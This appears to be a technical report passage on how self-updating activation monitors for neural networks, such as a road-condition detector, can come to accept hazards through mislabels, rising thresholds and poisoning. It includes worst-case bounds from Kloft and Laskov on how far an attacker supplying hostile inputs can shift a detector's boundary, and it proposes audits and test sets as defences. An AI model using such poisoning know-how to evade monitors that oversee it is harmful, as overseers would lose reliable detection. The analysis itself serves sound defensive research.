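If the activation vectors of black ice lie inside the region for wet roads, the monitor accepts them from the start. Nobody labels them, so the system never corrects the mistake. In experiments, detectors regularly accept some images that belong to none of the known classes.

Kueffner and colleagues use only the images the monitor flagged to calculate warning precision and the network's accuracy after retraining, so neither figure changes when a car drives onto ice without a warning.

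The system can eventually learn a hazard that lies only partly inside the known region. But if one image in 1,000 shows black ice and the monitor flags a tenth of these, the system would need three million images to collect 300 labels for ice, and would accept 2,700 images of ice in the meantime.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the monitor flags an image of ice that the network classified as wet, and a tired person confirms "wet". The system counts a false alarm and stores the image as an example of a wet road. It may also raise the threshold for wet roads.

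The stored image can do more damage than the higher threshold. The threshold formula limits how much a single outlier can affect a large class, but a rebuild of the monitor has no such limit and draws the boxes for wet roads to include the image of ice.

This route follows from the method's definition. Researchers have shown how errors spread through pseudo-labels, but the experiments on active monitoring and on the human-feedback methods took their labels from already labeled datasets. Yamada and colleagues suggest that existing techniques for learning from noisy labels could correct the estimated miss rate, but they have not tested this.

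Active monitoring reports a distance with each warning, which could help catch such mistakes. If the distance is large and the person still confirms the network's prediction, the system could ask a second person before storing the label.

### Correct labels on unusual inputs

Even a correct label can cause the monitor to accept hazardous inputs. For example, a wet road at sunset may produce strange reflections that trigger a warning. A person correctly confirms that the road is wet, and the monitor raises its threshold. The label applies to only one activation vector, but the higher threshold accepts many others, some of which may come from icy roads.

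The threshold multiplies the width of a box in every dimension, so the volume grows by

(new threshold / old threshold)^(number of dimensions)

The table shows the result for the three feature-layer sizes in Kueffner and colleagues' experiments and for a monitor that reads only ten dimensions.

| Change in threshold | 10 dimensions | 40 dimensions | 84 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
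| From 1 to 1.04 | 1.5 times | 5 times | 27 times | 23,000 times |
| From 1 to 1.4 | 29 times | 700,000 times | 2 trillion times | 3 × 10³⁷ times |

Principal component analysis usually leaves fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, so the growth in practice is probably smaller than the table's figure for the full layer. Stretching only the side that a vector exceeded adds far less volume. If a vector is 1.4 radii from the centre in one dimension and inside the box in all others, the box's width in that dimension, and therefore its volume, grows by 20%, however many dimensions there are.

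Although the volume is 700,000 times as large, the number of hazards that the monitor accepts need not grow by the same factor, because much of the added space lies where many neurons have extreme values at once, and real images may never produce such vectors. But the person's label provides no evidence about nearly all of the added space, and an existing safety proof does not cover it either.

Small increases in the threshold also add up. For an original digit class with about 6,000 images, one false alarm at a distance of 1.8 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.04. If the cluster centres stay where they are, 14 such false alarms raise it to 1.41. As long as labels arrive one at a time, the threshold does not fall between rebuilds.

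The rule that triggers these increases takes account of false alarms but not misses. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 images of ice and also gives 20 false alarms. Its warning precision is 90/110, or 0.82, below the target of 0.9, so the system raises the threshold. If the new threshold halves both kinds of warning, the monitor flags 45 images of ice and gives 10 false alarms. Precision is still 0.82, so the system raises the threshold again after the next false alarm, although misses have grown from 10 to 55.

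No experiment has measured how many hazards enter this way. Kueffner and colleagues compared moving and fixed thresholds only by their warning precision.

### Recognised but still dangerous

A hazard can also stop triggering warnings because the system has learned to classify it correctly. Suppose people label 300 images of black ice, and the network learns it as a fourth class. The monitor then correctly accepts the prediction "ice". But if the car used to slow down only because of the warning, it now drives onto the ice without slowing down.

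When the monitor accepts an input, this is evidence that the network has recognised it, but the system's next action may still be unsafe. Yamada and colleagues illustrate their method with a detector for brain scans whose known classes are healthy brains and brains with tumours. Scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease are foreign. An accepted scan may therefore show a tumour, and the hospital needs a procedure for treating it. For a class that the system learns during operation, there may be no such procedure yet.

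Active monitoring adds another danger, because only the retrained copy of the network can output "ice". If the car's controls follow the original network, they still receive "wet", but the monitor no longer raises a warning because it checks the copy's prediction.

The method's purpose implies that hazardous inputs can enter the known region this way, but its experiments did not include a vehicle or robot that had to act on the result. Engineers can prevent the problem by keeping the car at low speed on ice, even after the warnings stop, until they have tested and approved a way to drive on it.

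### How far a deliberate shift can move a detector

All of these routes can occur without bad intentions, but someone who can supply inputs to a learning system might also try to move its boundary on purpose. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker could move the boundary of a simple detector. Its known region is a ball of fixed radius centred on the average of its past data. The detector learns from new inputs without anyone checking them, and the ball moves with the average. Kloft and Laskov measured how many radii the centre shifts towards a foreign input that the attacker wants the detector to accept. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, so their results describe the worst case.

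If the detector starts with *n* inputs and never forgets any, then after *i* hostile inputs

shift ≤ ln(1 + *i* / *n*)

If a detector keeps every input, each new one has less influence as the data accumulate. Starting from 1,000 inputs, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,719 hostile inputs, and a shift of three radii takes at least 19,086. However, the detector becomes slow to follow genuine changes. If it instead discards an old input for each new one, *i* hostile inputs can produce a shift of up to *i* / *n* radii, where *n* is the number of stored inputs, so a shift of three radii can take only 3,000. In simulations that discarded the stored input most similar to the new one, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of hostile inputs, and it grew faster in higher dimensions.

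These formulas apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, ordinary inputs keep pulling the centre back. Each hostile input pushes it outwards by at most 1/*n* radii. Each ordinary input pulls it back on average by *D*/*n*, where *D* is the current shift, so the pull grows with the distance. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives

average shift ≤ ν / (1 − ν)

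An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, even with unlimited time. Kloft and Laskov assumed that ordinary inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution centred on the detector's starting point, and that all lie within one radius of it. For this first version, they also assumed that the detector learns from every ordinary input, even one outside the shifted ball.

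The last assumption is unrealistic. Because the ball has a fixed size, moving it leaves some ordinary inputs outside on the far side. The detector flags these inputs and no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attacker can move it faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit α on the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. If false alarms exceed the limit, the system returns to an earlier safe state and suspends learning. At most a share α of the ordinary inputs can then stop pulling, and the bound becomes

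average shift ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For this version they also assumed that the ordinary data are symmetric about their centre. The table gives the largest average shift in radii.

| Attacker's share of the data | No ordinary inputs lost | False-alarm limit 0.5% | False-alarm limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
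| 50% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

A small shift can still be enough if the hazard lies close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept them. For one type, the formula gave a threshold of about 15%, and in a simulation the attempt failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

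### From unchecked data to labelled data

Correct labels would stop most such attempts. An image of ice with the label "ice" does not enter the data for wet roads, no matter how often someone presents it. An attacker would need labelling mistakes or genuine but unusual images of wet roads. Systems that learn from pseudo-labels are closer to the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, because nobody checks most of what they learn.

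However, the numerical bounds do not apply to active monitoring. Kloft and Laskov's detector learns from a hostile input only if it lies within one radius of the detector's centre, which limits the size of each step. Active monitoring learns from flagged inputs, which lie outside the boundary and may be far away. It also never adds the ordinary inputs that it accepts, so misleading inputs can make up a much larger share of the new labelled data than of the stream. For example, if 1% of all inputs are misleading and the monitor flags 10% of the stream, including every misleading input, then misleading inputs make up 10% of the new labelled data.

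The limit on false alarms would not work either. It detects a shift because a ball of fixed size must exclude some ordinary inputs when it moves. A growing region still covers all the inputs it covered before, and its false alarms become rarer as it takes in more hazards. Active monitoring even enlarges the region when false alarms are frequent, whereas Kloft and Laskov's system would stop learning. The corresponding protection for a growing region is a limit on the miss rate, like the one Vishwakarma and colleagues use, although the miss rate can exceed that limit for a while after the foreign inputs change.

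The advantage of a long memory partly carries over, because Active monitoring keeps its training data, as does a system that represents each class by the average of all its labelled examples. Newly learned classes are the easiest to distort because they are built from few examples. If all new examples lie within one radius, the bound for a detector that never forgets allows a class built from 300 images to shift by one radius after 516 misleading examples, and a class built from three images to shift as far after six.

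The later paper *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) considers attackers who observe a system as it learns and adjust their inputs accordingly. It presents a way to compute certified bounds on the damage they can do and uses these bounds to design more robust learning methods. One motivation is large models that learn from the feedback of untrusted users. To apply such a bound to an activation monitor, researchers would also have to model which inputs the monitor flags and how often people mislabel them.

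### Audits and a fixed test set

Among the available safeguards, only audit labelling can find a hazard that nobody anticipated and the monitor already accepts. It needs many labels, as the earlier calculations showed, but after an update people could focus on inputs that the old monitor would have flagged and the new one accepts. If these make up 1% of the stream, labelling all of them takes 100 labels per 10,000 inputs, while auditing a fifth of all accepted inputs takes nearly 2,000. The system would need to keep the old monitor running for comparison. It would also need some random audits of the other accepted inputs, because the focused checks cannot find hazards that both monitors accept.

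Audits alone do not solve the other problems. A person who once mistook ice for a wet road may make the same mistake during an audit, so a second person should check some of the labels. An audit also records no error when the network correctly recognises ice but the car then drives too fast.

A fixed test set of known hazards requires less labeling work, because people label it only once. Engineers would run each proposed monitor on these images and reject an update that accepts hazards the old monitor flagged. They would need to store the original images, since retraining the network may change the activation vectors. The set must also stay out of training, or the monitor could learn to reject those images without improving on others.

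If the monitor flags all of 300 independently chosen hazard images, engineers can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of hazards of that kind. Testing many proposed updates weakens this conclusion, because one may pass by luck. The conclusion also does not extend to hazards missing from the test images. Testing with images of ice and oil spills would not reveal that the monitor has begun to accept flooded roads.

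### Undoing an update

When an audit or a test uncovers a mistake, the system should be able to reverse it. Some updates are easy to undo. If a neuron's average over ten images of a class is 0.42 and one mislabelled image contributed 0.60, removing that image returns the average to 0.40. A box is harder to restore, because where its boundary would be without a particular image cannot be worked out from its current limits alone.

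To undo the effect of wrong labels, the system could store the labelled images, remove the mislabelled ones and rebuild the monitor from the rest. This is better than saving a copy of the limits before every change and restoring an old one. The copies take very little storage, but restoring one also removes every correct update made since. Active monitoring already stores the images, but it would also need to record which labels raised each threshold.

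Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from them, in order to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Operators of a monitor that learns from labels could use the same delay to have a second person check doubtful labels and to run the hazard test before the update takes effect, but false alarms would continue for another day.

### Remembering what to reject

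Besides protecting the known region from bad updates, a system can use labelled hazards to get better at rejecting similar inputs. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) tested this idea for networks that find and classify several objects in an image. A small additional network uses the main network's activation vector for each object to classify the object as known or foreign. People confirm or correct this classification, without having to name the foreign object. The main network and its list of known classes never change.

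The additional network has four hidden layers and outputs a single score. One training objective pulls known objects together and separates them from foreign ones, and a second finds the direction that best divides the two groups. The system stores the activation vectors of all labelled objects, about four kilobytes each, and reuses them whenever new labels arrive so it does not forget earlier foreign objects.

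Caldarella and colleagues simulated an initial training session and four rounds of feedback, each with different foreign classes. After every session, they tested the system on foreign classes it had never seen. The table shows the share of these unfamiliar objects that the system accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known objects.

| Network trained on / tested on | After initial training | After all feedback |
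|---|---|---|
| VOC / COCO | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| COCO / OpenImages | 65.6% | 41.5% |

VOC, COCO and OpenImages are collections of everyday photographs. In both tests, the miss rate fell by more than a third. Labels for one kind of foreign object therefore helped the system reject other kinds too, which a list of forbidden images could not have done. A network trained only to separate the two groups, without pulling similar objects together, improved less, by 2.5 percentage points in the first test and from 64.9% to 50.2% in the second.

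The remaining miss rates are far too high for hazards such as black ice. The experiment also gave the system labels for whole groups of known and foreign objects, including foreign objects it would have accepted. A monitor that receives labels only for flagged inputs would learn nothing from its misses, so it would probably improve less. The labels came from finished datasets, so the experiment did not show how labeling mistakes affect the result.

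Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, proposes a way to remember foreign examples without any retraining. The method estimates how reliable a prediction is by comparing the input's vector with stored training examples. It starts with the nearest example and counts how many in a row belong to the predicted class and were themselves classified correctly. This count, *q*, is the similarity. The method combines it with *d*, a value between 0 and 1 that is higher when the nearest example is closer, and with the network's output *z* for each class:

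probability of class *i* = (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *zᵢ*) / sum of (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*) over all classes

Suppose a system distinguishes only wet and dry roads and gives an image of ice an output of 2 for "wet" and 0 for "dry". If the nearest 100 stored examples are all correctly classified wet roads and *d* is 0.8, the probability of "wet" is 99.9%. If people then store an almost identical image labelled "ice", it becomes the nearest example. The network can never predict "ice", so the count stops immediately and *q* is 0. The probability of "wet" falls to about 80%, even though *d* rises to almost 1. The method's full selection rule rejects every input with a similarity of 0, whatever its probability.

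A single stored hazard can make the rule reject many images. In one of Schmaltz's experiments, the rule required a similarity of at least 52. At that setting, the rule would reject any image with the stored ice among its 52 nearest examples. This protects against similar images of ice, but if someone mistakenly labels an ordinary wet road as foreign, many other wet roads will trigger false alarms. People can notice that mistake from the false alarms, but a mistake that enlarges the known region produces no warnings.

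Schmaltz says adding foreign examples may be a useful alternative to training an extra "foreign" class, but did not test it and left the comparison to future work. The experiments used language models to classify film reviews and factual statements, so they provide no direct evidence about images. The method must store its training vectors and search them for every new input.

### Measuring the risk

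To measure how often updates cause a monitor to accept hazards, researchers need a set of hazardous images that the system never learns from. They would run the monitor on this set, let it learn from a separate stream, and then run it on the set again. The main result would be the share of hazards flagged in the first run that the monitor accepts in the second.

The overall miss rate can hide part of this change. Suppose the original monitor flags 900 of 1,000 hazards and accepts 100. After learning, it accepts 70 of the 900 it used to flag and flags ten of the 100 it used to accept. The miss rate rises from 10% to 16%, while the monitor now accepts 7.8% of the hazards it used to flag. Researchers should report both figures for each kind of hazard, since a monitor could miss every image of ice and still have low overall rates.

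Repeating the run with the same images in the same order, and changing one thing at a time, could reveal the cause. A run with fixed thresholds would show how much damage the rising thresholds do, and a run with 5% wrong labels would show the effect of labeling mistakes. Hazards in the stream should be rare, perhaps one image in 1,000. As in the work of Caldarella and colleagues, the test set should also include kinds of hazard that never appear in the stream.

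For hazards that the system has learned to recognise, researchers would have to measure unsafe behaviour instead of counting warnings. They would need to connect the monitor to a simulated car, teach it to recognise black ice, and count how often the car still drives onto the ice too fast.
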